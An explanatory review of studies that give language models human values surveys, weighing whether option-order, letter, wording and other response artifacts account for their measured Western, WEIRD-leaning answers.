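# Do response artifacts explain the Western skew measured in language models?

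## How language models are surveyed, and what a Western skew would be

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and similar systems run on such models. To learn what values the models express, researchers often give them questionnaires written for people. Many report that the answers resemble those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) put ten questions from international values surveys to five GPT models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. All five models gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

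Critics suspect that the skew comes from how the models are surveyed. A response artifact is a feature of an answer that comes from how a question is presented, not from what it asks. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, questions from a United States census survey. The order and lettering of the options largely determined the answers, and once the researchers averaged out those effects, the answers tended toward an even spread over the options. The questions concerned matters like health insurance, not values, but the researchers report a similar pattern on the opinion surveys used in earlier studies. If artifacts are this strong, a similarity between a model's answers and those of people in Sweden or New Zealand might mean very little.

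The two camps often argue about different claims. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) again found the Western lean in a panel of twelve models, but they also found that any single model's position was often too unstable to interpret. Understanding how these findings can both be true requires some background on the human surveys and on how researchers question models.

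### WEIRD societies and the surveys of human values

The acronym WEIRD comes from psychology. In their review *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan criticized behavioral scientists for making claims about humans in general from samples of WEIRD societies alone. They found that members of these societies were frequent outliers across fields from visual perception to fairness and moral reasoning. A model that resembles them is therefore not close to a human average.

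Countries can also be more or less WEIRD. One index uses answers to the World Values Survey to measure each country's cultural distance from the United States, on a scale from 0 (the United States itself) to a theoretical maximum of 1. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?* uses this index to assess how WEIRD the samples in organizational research are.

The World Values Survey began in the early 1980s and has run seven waves of interviews. A sister project, the European Values Study, has run five, with many of the same questions. Researchers merge the two into the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), the human data they usually compare language models against. The merged file holds 666,907 respondents from about 120 countries and territories, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024).

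Two political scientists, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condensed this material into a cultural map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include individual autonomy and tolerance of diversity. Populations tend to move toward the upper right as they grow richer and better educated. A Western skew and a skew toward the rich and educated would therefore move a model in much the same direction on this map, so its position cannot be used to distinguish them.

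The map rests on ten questions. In the form in which Tao and colleagues gave them to the GPT models, they were:

| Topic | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) |
| Trust | A (most people can be trusted) or B (one must be very careful) |
| Greater respect for authority in future | 1 (good thing), 2 (don't mind), 3 (bad thing) |
| Signing a petition | A (have done it), B (might do it), C (never would) |
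| Importance of God | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) |
| Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) |
| Abortion | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) |
| National pride | 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud) |
| Aims for the country (post-materialist index) | The two most important of four: order, more say for the people, fighting rising prices, free speech |
| Qualities to teach children (autonomy index) | Up to five of eleven, among them independence, obedience and religious faith |

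Getting from ten answers to two coordinates takes a few steps. The researcher first standardizes each answer: subtract the human mean for that question and divide by the standard deviation, so that a 4-point and a 10-point scale count alike. Principal component analysis then looks for weighted sums of the ten standardized answers along which respondents differ most, and a rotation makes each sum lean on as few questions as possible. The first two sums, PC1 and PC2, become the axes after a fixed rescaling:

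x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular-rational)

Tao and colleagues ran this on 393,536 individual respondents from the survey waves of 2005 to 2022 and averaged the scores by country, which left 107 countries and territories with a position. The two axes captured 39% of the variation between individuals. (Between countries the share is much higher; Inglehart and Welzel put it above 70%.)

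Nguyen and Ahmad instead averaged each country's answers first and ran the analysis on 88 country means. The order of averaging doesn't by itself change a weighted sum, but analyzing country means changes the weights and the standard deviation used as the divisor. Country means vary less than individual people's answers, so the same gap in raw answers generally spans more map units. The two studies' coordinates therefore come from the same formula but are not quite on the same scale.

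Researchers build the map from human survey data only, then place a model on it by applying the resulting weights to the model's ten answers. A country would average 10 on the homosexuality question only if every respondent answered 10, but a model can score 10 with a single reply, as GPT-4o and three others did in Nguyen and Ahmad's tests. For this reason alone, models can land outside the range of real societies.

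The other questionnaire that recurs in this literature is Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which has 24 questions. Hofstede described cultures along six dimensions: power distance, individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term versus short-term orientation, and indulgence versus restraint. In the *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (Geert Hofstede BV, 2013), respondents first rate how important various features of an ideal job would be to them, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5.

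The module's human data are harder to compare with a model's answers than the IVS data are. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, point out that the country data come from the original module and not from any revised version, so a study that compares a model's answers to the 2013 questions with those country scores is using two different questionnaires. Researchers also adapt the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, changed them from the second person to the third and put them all on a five-point agreement scale.

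### Putting a question to a model, and reading the answer

To ask a GPT model about happiness, Tao and colleagues began the prompt with a role: "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." They then asked how happy the respondent would say they are, all things considered, and spelled out the four-point scale. They instructed the model to reply with a number from the scale and give no reasons. The prompt ended with "Your score number:", which makes a digit the natural continuation.

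The researchers then read the text the model generated. They repeated each question under ten descriptions of the respondent ("a typical person", "a world citizen") and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to zero, so the model almost always returned its most likely answer. This gives one answer per prompt but doesn't show how close the second most likely answer was. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, kept the temperature at 1 and collected 50 valid replies per question, which gives a spread of answers more like a poll's. Generated text may also need cleaning. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes put its choice inside a sentence about being a person from Japan, and Tao and colleagues extracted the numbers by hand.

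In the other method, the model doesn't write anything. The researcher labels the options A, B, C and so on, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks up the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). These probabilities rarely sum to one, so the researcher rescales them until they do. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 on continuations that are not answers. After rescaling, A has 75% and B has 25%. This method is convenient because it gives a full distribution from a single query, but the result can look like a firm opinion even when the model would most likely have written something else.

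There are also two ways to compare a model's answers with people's. On the cultural map, the comparison is the straight-line distance between the model's dot and a country's dot. Each dot represents average answers, which don't show how widely the answers are spread. For example, a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 has the same mean, 5.5, as a country where half answer 5 and half answer 6.

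Distribution measures keep that difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a model's answer shares R and a population's shares C is

KL(R ‖ C) = Σ R(i) × log( R(i) / C(i) ),

summed over the options i. It is zero when the two match and grows as they part. But it has a trap of its own. Take a model that answers a yes/no question by coin flip, 50 to 50. Its divergence from a country split 60 to 40 is about 0.02, and from a country split 95 to 5 about 0.83. The coin flipper appears far closer to the divided country, although it has expressed no view. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that many reported resemblances are of this sort: models look most like whichever groups have the most evenly spread answers.

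Averaging a model's answers does not remove the problem. A model that answers at random will average out to the midpoint of every scale, which may be far from the typical human answer. If most people worldwide answer near the low end of a scale, the model will look liberal or conservative by comparison, depending on which view the high end represents.

### The artifacts

Seven kinds recur in the studies.

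- Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list. A model would say that having children is "essential" to a woman's fulfillment more often when that option comes first than when it comes last.
- Label bias attaches to the letter or number. The model picks whatever stands behind "A", even after someone has moved "A" away from the top.
- Agreement bias (survey researchers call it acquiescence) is a lean toward yes. "Wouldn't you agree that the country is more united now?" gets more assent than a plain choice between "more united" and "more divided".
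- Scale format covers the number of points, their direction, the presence of a midpoint, and whether the reply is a digit or a phrase. Without "kept about as is", a respondent with no wish to change the size of the military has to pick a side.
- Wording effects come from rephrasing the question or the instructions around it, for example when a combative tone replaces a neutral one and the answer changes.
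- Sampling noise is what remains when nothing changes: the same prompt, sent ten times, brings back a 6, a 7 and an 8.
- Refusal leaves a hole in the data. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions.

People show several of these response biases too, and survey designers have long experience in limiting them, but that experience does not carry over directly to language models. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine 2023 models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families with changes to the questions that are known to affect people's answers, and with typos that are known not to. No model matched the human pattern across all the biases, and every model's answers shifted significantly with some of the typos.

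The ten questions behind the cultural map are not all scored in the same direction, so an artifact can produce an odd mix of apparent values. A model that tended to choose high digits would appear tolerant of homosexuality and abortion, but also devout, unhappy and unpatriotic. Some of these effects cancel when the answers are weighted and combined, and some do not. The rest of the argument relies on the distinction between artifacts that push answers in a consistent direction and those that scatter them.

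### Five claims that share one name

People use "Western skew" for at least five claims, and an artifact can sink one of them while another stays afloat.

The most modest claim is that models share a skew, meaning that most or all of those tested differ from the average of human societies in the same direction. Independent noise is unlikely to explain this, since it would push some models one way and some the other. An artifact could produce a shared skew only if it affected nearly all models in the same way and happened to favor the Western end of the questions. Possible artifacts include a shared preference for certain labels, near-random answering if the scale midpoints lie on the Western side of human opinion, and prompting every model in English. Whether models share a skew can also depend on the axis. In the study by Tao and colleagues, all five GPT models leaned toward self-expression,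 but they differed on the secular axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average.

A second claim is that a given model is nearest to a given country. Any scatter in the measurements can undo it. Tao and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra. Nguyen and Ahmad moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, on their own slightly different scale, just by changing the tone of the instructions. Even if averaging over many prompts steadies the estimate, the researcher still chooses which prompts to average over.

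Researchers also rank models by how Western they are. An artifact that shifts every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but artifacts of unequal strength can distort it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the preference for "A" especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size). A ranking of small against large models may therefore partly reflect their ability to take multiple-choice tests. Refusals also distort rankings when one model answers ten questions and another only eight. Noise that is small compared with the distance between Sweden and Jordan can still be larger than the difference between two models.

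Even a flawless measurement of the skew would not establish that it comes from training data. Tao and colleagues list several possible causes: English prompts, unbalanced training text, the values of a development team based in the United States, and the human feedback used to tune a model after its initial training. Prompt language is the artifact that competes most directly with the training-data explanation, because it is part of the test and could produce the same pattern. The coin-flip explanation also competes, because it predicts which populations a model will seem to resemble without reference to its training data. To support the causal claim, a study would have to vary the training data while keeping the test fixed.

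The last and most ambitious claim is that the answers reflect values that also guide what a model does. Psychologists distinguish reliability, getting the same answer on repetition, from validity, measuring what the test claims to measure. Removing every artifact listed above would improve only reliability. A model could answer 10 on the homosexuality question under every order, label and wording, and that would still not show how it advises a teenager or edits a newspaper column. Human answers to the World Values Survey do correlate with behavior, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. The questionnaire format itself, which requires a digit and leaves no room for reasons, threatens this claim, so the claim has to be tested with other tasks. Khan and colleagues, for instance, had models judge job applicants' cover letters rewritten to sound individualist or collectivist,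 with no question about values in the prompt.

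## Survey studies that report a Western skew

Between 2023 and 2026, six teams gave language models human value surveys and reported that the answers matched Western populations best. They asked between ten and 2,556 questions and tested models ranging from GPT-3 to 2025 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Five of the six took questions from the World Values Survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate surveys.

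### Whole surveys, compared country by country

AI researchers often describe a model's performance as "human-level" without specifying which humans they mean. To investigate this, *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared a GPT model's answers with those of 94,278 people from 65 nations, using questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to each question through OpenAI's API, roughly the size of one country's sample. After cleaning, 262 variables remained.

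A cluster analysis, which groups populations by how similar their answers are, put GPT next to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group included Canada, New Zealand, Great Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest from GPT.

For each nation, the researchers calculated a similarity score by correlating the average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables. The main result was a correlation of −0.70 between these scores and cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the nations. GPT's answers therefore tended to match a population less well the further it was culturally from the American one. The similarity scores also correlated positively with the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85), income per person (0.85) and internet access (0.69).

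A correlation ignores any constant shift, so if all of GPT's answers had run one point too high, the scores would have stayed the same. Errors that vary from question to question can still change the scores. GPT was closest to the United States, but it did not fit any population especially well. When Atari and colleagues reduced the answers to their main dimensions of variation, GPT was an outlier from all human populations on the third and fourth.

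Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used a much larger set of questions in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 353 questions from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. They tested one model, built by their employer Anthropic, and recorded the probability it gave each option instead of collecting written answers.

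For each question they compared the model's distribution with each country's, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute it, take the average of the two distributions, M = (P + Q)/2, and measure how far each one diverges from that average:

JS distance = √( ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M) )

With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The similarity score is one minus the distance, averaged over the questions. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

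This measure, too, favors evenly divided countries. A model that gives two answers equal probability gets a similarity of 0.91 with a country split 60 to 40, and 0.55 with one split 95 to 5. But the probabilities from Anthropic's model were often far from even. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Evenly spread answers can't explain the Western skew on questions like that one, but a strong preference for a particular answer letter still could.

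Durmus and colleagues also looked for a cause. The model's training text was mostly in English, and the human feedback used to tune it came mostly from North Americans. To the researchers' surprise, the amount of feedback training did not strongly affect whose opinions the model resembled. This is weak evidence against human feedback as the source of the skew. The researchers also warned that the surveys have limited validity for models and that measurement artifacts could bias the results.

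Two years later, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) combined the two approaches in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, sampling many answers per question, as Atari and colleagues had, and comparing distributions with a Jensen–Shannon measure. The questions again came from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3, BLOOM (an open model trained on text in 46 natural languages) and Qwen (trained mainly on Chinese and English).

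They also tested each component of WEIRD separately. They coded each country as Western or not and used a published index for each of the other components, such as average years of schooling for "educated" and Freedom House's political rights score for "democratic". For each model, they ranked the countries by similarity to the model and compared that ranking with the ranking on each component using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

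GPT-3.5 had a tau of 0.42 for "democratic" and 0.28 for "Western". The corresponding values were 0.30 and 0.11 for BLOOM, and 0.30 and 0.14 for Qwen. All five models had positive coefficients on all five letters of WEIRD, so even the least WEIRD model leaned in that direction.

Zhou and colleagues attribute BLOOM's low scores to its multilingual training. They may be right, but a model that is worse at answering multiple-choice questions could also get low scores, because noise in its answers would blur the ranking of countries. Some of the published answers also look like agreement bias. The researchers had other models judge whether each answer violated a human right, and in five of the seven examples of violations they list, a model chose "agree". For instance, Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". A model biased toward agreeing would give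 that answer regardless of what it had learned about men.

The human-rights results only partly fit the idea of a trade-off between cultural diversity and human rights. The judges flagged 11.9% of GPT-4's answers and 15.6% of BLOOM's, but they flagged nearly the same share of answers from GPT-3.5, the WEIRDest model (13.9%), and Qwen (14.0%).

Two of these studies disagree about how strongly similarity to GPT is related to national income. Atari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.65 for normally distributed data. Zhou and colleagues found a tau of 0.17 for GPT-3.5. Both teams used the same survey wave and sampled OpenAI models, though not necessarily the same one. The most obvious difference is that one compared average answers and the other compared whole distributions. Both methods show a skew in the same direction, but its apparent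 strength and its link to wealth may depend heavily on the method.

Using the whole survey is also a problem because some of its questions are about the respondent's circumstances, not values. When asked how often police or soldiers interfere with private life in the neighborhood, GPT-3.5 answered "not at all", as did 77% of Singaporeans. A model has no neighborhood, and a reassuring answer to such a question will make it look like a resident of a safe, rich country. This adds to the measured skew without reflecting views on tolerance or religion, though it isn't a response artifact in the usual sense.

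### From ten answers to a point on the map

Tao and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking only the ten questions behind the cultural map. They plotted one point on the map for each of their ten descriptions of the respondent, then averaged the points to get the model's position. GPT-3's position rests on a single description because OpenAI retired the model early.

GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 map units from Sweden, and GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 from the Netherlands. GPT-4 was farther from even its closest countries, Australia (0.86) and Iceland (0.97). Jordan was the most distant country for these three models and GPT-4o, at between 4.1 and 5.1 units.

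These models' positions on the map are hard to explain by random answering. Random answers would average out near the middle of each scale, but Sweden is at the edge of the human range. Either learned values or a systematic response artifact pushed the answers consistently toward one end.

OpenAI made all five of these models and kept their parameters private. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the procedure on five open-weight models, with the same questions, projection and temperature of zero. These models also fell close together on the self-expression side of the map. The table gives each model's average distance from the countries on the map, first with a generic respondent and then with the country named in the prompt.

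| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 (16×17B) | 2.82 | 2.01 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 |

The open-weight models start out about as far from the average country as the GPT models did, so the result doesn't depend on one company's private models or on anything hidden in its software. The evidence still comes from American developers' models (Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google and GPT-OSS from OpenAI). All ten models also predate the leading systems of late 2026.

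### What happens when the prompt names a country

The right-hand column of the table covers a different question, whether a model can answer as someone from another country would. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied only this question in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*. They gave ChatGPT the 24 questions of Hofstede's survey and named a nationality in every prompt, as in "For an average Chinese, doing work that is interesting is...". They did this for the United States, China, Germany, Japan and Spain, and concluded that ChatGPT aligned best with American culture.

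The data give that conclusion little support. Each correlation between ChatGPT and a country rests on six data points, one per Hofstede dimension. For the United States it was 0.70, with a p-value of 0.12, so a correlation at least this strong would occur about one time in eight if there were no relationship. When the prompt began "In the American culture setting" instead of "For an average American", the correlation fell to 0.41. For China, the same change of phrasing moved the correlation from −0.77 to +0.32. Of the 18 correlations in the paper, only one (for Spain) has a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one.

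Hofstede's scoring does have a useful property. Each dimension score is a weighted sum of differences between answers,

S = λ₀(Q₀ − Q₁) + λ₁(Q₂ − Q₃) + C,

where the four Qs are the average answers to four questions and C is a constant. If a model adds one point to every answer, the differences stay the same and so does the score. A uniform lean toward high or low numbers therefore cancels out.

But ChatGPT's answers moved in less uniform ways too. Cao and colleagues took the question about interesting work and fed the model extra text before asking it again. An irrelevant text moved the answer furthest, from 1.5 to 3.5 on the five-point scale. (The researchers nonetheless describe the model as keeping its own opinion when it was given irrelevant material.)

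Tao and colleagues' results with named countries are much clearer. When they told GPT-4o that it was born and living in Jordan, the distance between its answers and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Naming the country reduced the distance for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model. A pure preference for a position or a label could not cause this, because it would produce the same answers whichever country the prompt named. The models' answers therefore depend at least partly on what the prompt means. Artifacts could still affect the default answers, because a prompt about "an average human being" gives a model less information, which may leave more room for them.

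Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can also move its answers further from that country's. GPT-4o's default position was 0.20 from Finland, but when Tao and colleagues asked it to answer as a Finn, the distance grew to 2.43. Something similar happened with Switzerland and Luxembourg. The default position therefore doesn't show how GPT-4o portrays a Finn, since its answers changed when it was asked to answer as one.

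Durmus and colleagues saw the same tendency to overshoot in individual answers. About 31% of Russians and about 31% of Americans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The Anthropic model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond.

Eren and colleagues used software to search for the best instruction, and tested the results on countries left out of the search. The average distance for Llama 4 fell from 2.01 to 0.82. For Llama 3.3, the simple "You are a citizen of..." did at least as well as any instruction the software found. A model's answers when asked to speak for a country clearly depend a lot on how the researcher asks.

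### What each study controlled for

In the table below, a dash means that the study's main text describes no such control.

| Study | Option order | Paraphrase | Repeated sampling | Reversed items | Prompt language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues | – | – | 1,000 answers per question | – | English |
| Durmus and colleagues | – | – | Not needed (reads probabilities) | – | English, Russian, Chinese, Turkish |
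| Cao and colleagues | – | Two English phrasings | – | Partly, through the scoring | English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Spanish |
| Tao and colleagues | – | Ten descriptions of the respondent | None (temperature 0) | – | English |
| Zhou and colleagues | – | – | As many answers as human respondents | – | English |
| Eren and colleagues | – | Several descriptions of the respondent | None (temperature 0) | – | English |

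As the first column shows, none of the six studies describes shuffling the answer options, even though option order was among the strongest influences on the answers in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' tests. Zhou and colleagues used one fixed format for all five models so that differences in the prompt could not explain differences between models. This is sensible for ranking models, but it also preserves any artifact that the models share.

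The paraphrasing was also narrow. Tao and colleagues replaced "average human being" with near-synonyms, making small changes such as "person" to "individual", and left the questions themselves alone. They found no systematic effect of the wording but said that this was not a comprehensive test.

Repeated sampling deals with noise and nothing else. If a model prefers whichever option comes first, 1,000 samples will measure that preference very precisely.

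The language column matters most for explaining the skew. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. English prompts were therefore not the whole cause, at least in that model.

### Shared tolerance, uneven secularism

The studies agree most on self-expression values such as tolerance. All ten models in the two map studies leaned toward these values, as did the models in Nguyen and Ahmad's panel of twelve. The GPT-3.5 answers that Zhou and colleagues report fit this pattern. One was agreement that immigration strengthens cultural diversity, an answer given by 71% of Dutch respondents and 19% of Iraqis. Another was that a man is never justified in beating his wife, which 91% of New Zealanders and 23% of Tajikistanis also answered.

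Results on religion and authority are less consistent. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, with no trend over time. They suggest that human feedback made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular and that an extra reward signal in training may have moved GPT-4 back toward the world average, but they call their explanation for the later models speculation.

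The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo may be too small to need much explanation. GPT-4o was 0.45 units from Switzerland and GPT-4-turbo was 0.28, so the two are at most 0.73 units apart, even though the paper puts one on the more secular side and the other on the more traditional side. Nguyen and Ahmad moved a single model more than three times that far, on a slightly different scale, by changing the tone of the instructions. The differences between models on this axis could be real, but ten mild paraphrases are not enough to establish them.

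A follow-up study, *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026), tested how far naming a job in the prompt moves models along the two axes. The same five open-weight models answered the ten questions in 234 occupational roles, such as accountant, nurse and dancer. Averaged over the models, most occupational fields stayed on the self-expression side of the map. Accounting, insurance and cybersecurity shifted toward secular values and became somewhat less self-expressive, while religion and theology shifted toward traditional values. Some of this is expected, since a theologian should rate God as important. But the lean toward self-expression persisted across a wide range of roles, which the ten near-synonyms could not show.

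### How independent are these studies?

If several studies make unrelated errors, their average is more accurate than any one of them. If they make the same error, averaging helps very little. Suppose that n studies each have an error variance of σ² and that any two studies' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n ).

Averaging five studies with uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0) reduces the variance to a fifth of σ², the variance of a single study. If ρ is 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.84σ², and even sixty studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it further.

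Nobody has measured ρ for these studies, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Five used World Values Survey questions, mostly in English and always with fixed answer options. Four tested OpenAI's GPT models or ChatGPT, and a fifth included OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Eren and colleagues deliberately used the same procedure as Tao and colleagues. If the tolerant answer to a question is at the end of the scale that models favor, both teams will find the models tolerant.

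The same caution applies to the other comparisons based on this survey. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) summarizes one in which Liu, Kaneko and Chu tested seven models against 64 countries and found the closest alignment with the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland. This comparison is a useful check on Atari and colleagues' arithmetic and choice of model, but a much weaker check on whether the questionnaire works for models.

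Two of the 2023 studies provide more independent evidence. In one, Durmus and colleagues drew 86% of their questions from Pew and measured the model's answer probabilities, whereas most of the other studies used written answers. A peculiarity of the World Values Survey is therefore unlikely to have produced their result. However, they used the same multiple-choice format and tested only one model.

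Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two psychology tasks that involve no survey questions. In one, GPT had to say which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, are most closely related. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair things by category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). Over 1,100 runs with 20 such sets, GPT's pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The order of the three words could still have influenced GPT's choices.

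The other task asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am...". Its lists leaned toward personal traits, as WEIRD people's do, and away from family and social roles. Because the task had no answer options, option order and labels cannot explain that result, and later audits of free text rely on the same advantage. The comparison is still imperfect, because the people in the human samples were describing themselves, while GPT was describing an average person.

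## Experiments that shuffle the answer options

If a researcher always lists "very important" first, nobody can tell whether a model chose it for its meaning or its position. Asking again with the options in a different order helps separate the two. None of the six survey studies describes doing this, so evidence on option order has to come from other experiments.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments, the census-question test described earlier. They tested 43 models on 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, covering matters such as sex, education, work and income. The models date from 2019 to 2024 and have between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Others, including GPT-4, had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests and often to match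 human preferences. The researchers recorded each answer letter's probability and compared these probabilities with the census answers of about 3.2 million people.

### The preference for "A"

The first sign of trouble appeared before any shuffling. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, but most answer "no" to the question whether the person gave birth in the past 12 months. The models spread their answers about equally on both. To measure spread, the researchers used normalized entropy,

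H = − Σ p(i) log p(i) / log k,

where p(i) is the share of option i and k is the number of options. It is 0 when every answer falls on one option and 1 when the answers are perfectly even. In the models, H depended heavily on the size of the model and very little on the question.

The researchers then moved the answers around while leaving the letters in alphabetical order, so that "male" stood behind A in half of the prompts and behind B in the other half. A model that responded only to meaning would choose the letter A exactly 1/k of the time. The departure from that share is the A-bias:

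A-bias = P("A") − 1/k,

where P("A") is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders. On a four-option question, a model that always picks A scores 0.75 and one that never does scores −0.25. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and instruction tuning did little to reduce it. As the researchers point out, the order of the two options in the question about sex could decide whether GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

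In this design A always comes first, so a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the first position. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up on the smaller open models in which they randomized letters and positions separately. Both preferences appeared on most questions, but the letter preference was more common, and it persisted in larger models while the position preference weakened. The researchers suspected that "A" benefits from being a common first word in English sentences. When they relabeled option B as "I", an even more common first word, the small models switched to preferring "I". With letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, the letter preference weakened somewhat, but the models relied more on position.

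Rearranging the options also changes how models score on exam questions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on questions with one right answer. When they moved every right answer to A, the accuracy of Llama 30B rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, and when they moved them all to D, it fell to 41.2%. They measured bias as the standard deviation in a model's success rate across the letters of the right answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a widely used exam set, this was 5.5 percentage points. Scrambling the letters, so that B might come first and A third, lowered it only to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its choice lowered it to 1.0.

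In that model, then, the letters caused most of the bias. In others, such as Falcon 40B, a strong preference for certain positions remained without the letters. Whether letters or positions matter more is still an open question. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, describes the direction of option bias as disputed but its size as well established, and cites a test in which GPT-4 chose one slot up to 91.67% of the time.

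Whether letter preferences could explain the Western skew depends largely on whether models share them. On 1,000 exam questions with the right answers spread evenly over the letters, Llama 30B chose A most often (34.6%) and GPT-3.5-turbo chose C most often (32.3%). Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of one family with the same training data. Preferences like these would scatter models across the cultural map. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a bias toward A in every model, which could better explain a shared skew if A tends to label the Western answer.

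### What remains after shuffling

To remove such preferences, researchers average a model's answers over the different orders. The result is the adjusted response. For an answer o it is

R̄(o) = (1/N) Σ P(o | order j),

summed over the N orders. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 when "yes" is option A, and 0.30 when "yes" is option B. A single prompt could suggest strong agreement or strong disagreement. The adjusted response is 0.55 for "yes", and the A-bias is 0.25, because the letter A received 0.80 in one order and 0.70 in the other.

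Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, but ten can be ordered in more than 3.6 million. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested every order for questions with up to six options and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more options, with a limit of 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. Zheng and colleagues instead rotated the list one step at a time, which pairs each answer with each letter once and needs only as many prompts as there are options.

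After this averaging, base models of every size had normalized entropy close to 1 on every census question. The apparent differences between the models had come mostly from their letter and order preferences. The researchers also tried eight other ways of phrasing the prompt on the open models and reached the same conclusion.

The instruction-tuned models were a partial exception. Their adjusted answers varied more from question to question, though they were still generally more evenly split than the census answers. Moving away from an even split didn't reliably bring them closer to the American population. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the distance from the census only among the largest models, those above 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were still nearer to an even split than to Americans' answers.

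If a model always picks A, averaging its responses over the answer orders gives every answer the same share. This even adjusted response doesn't show that the model learned nothing about the answers, because its preference for the letter would hide anything it had learned.

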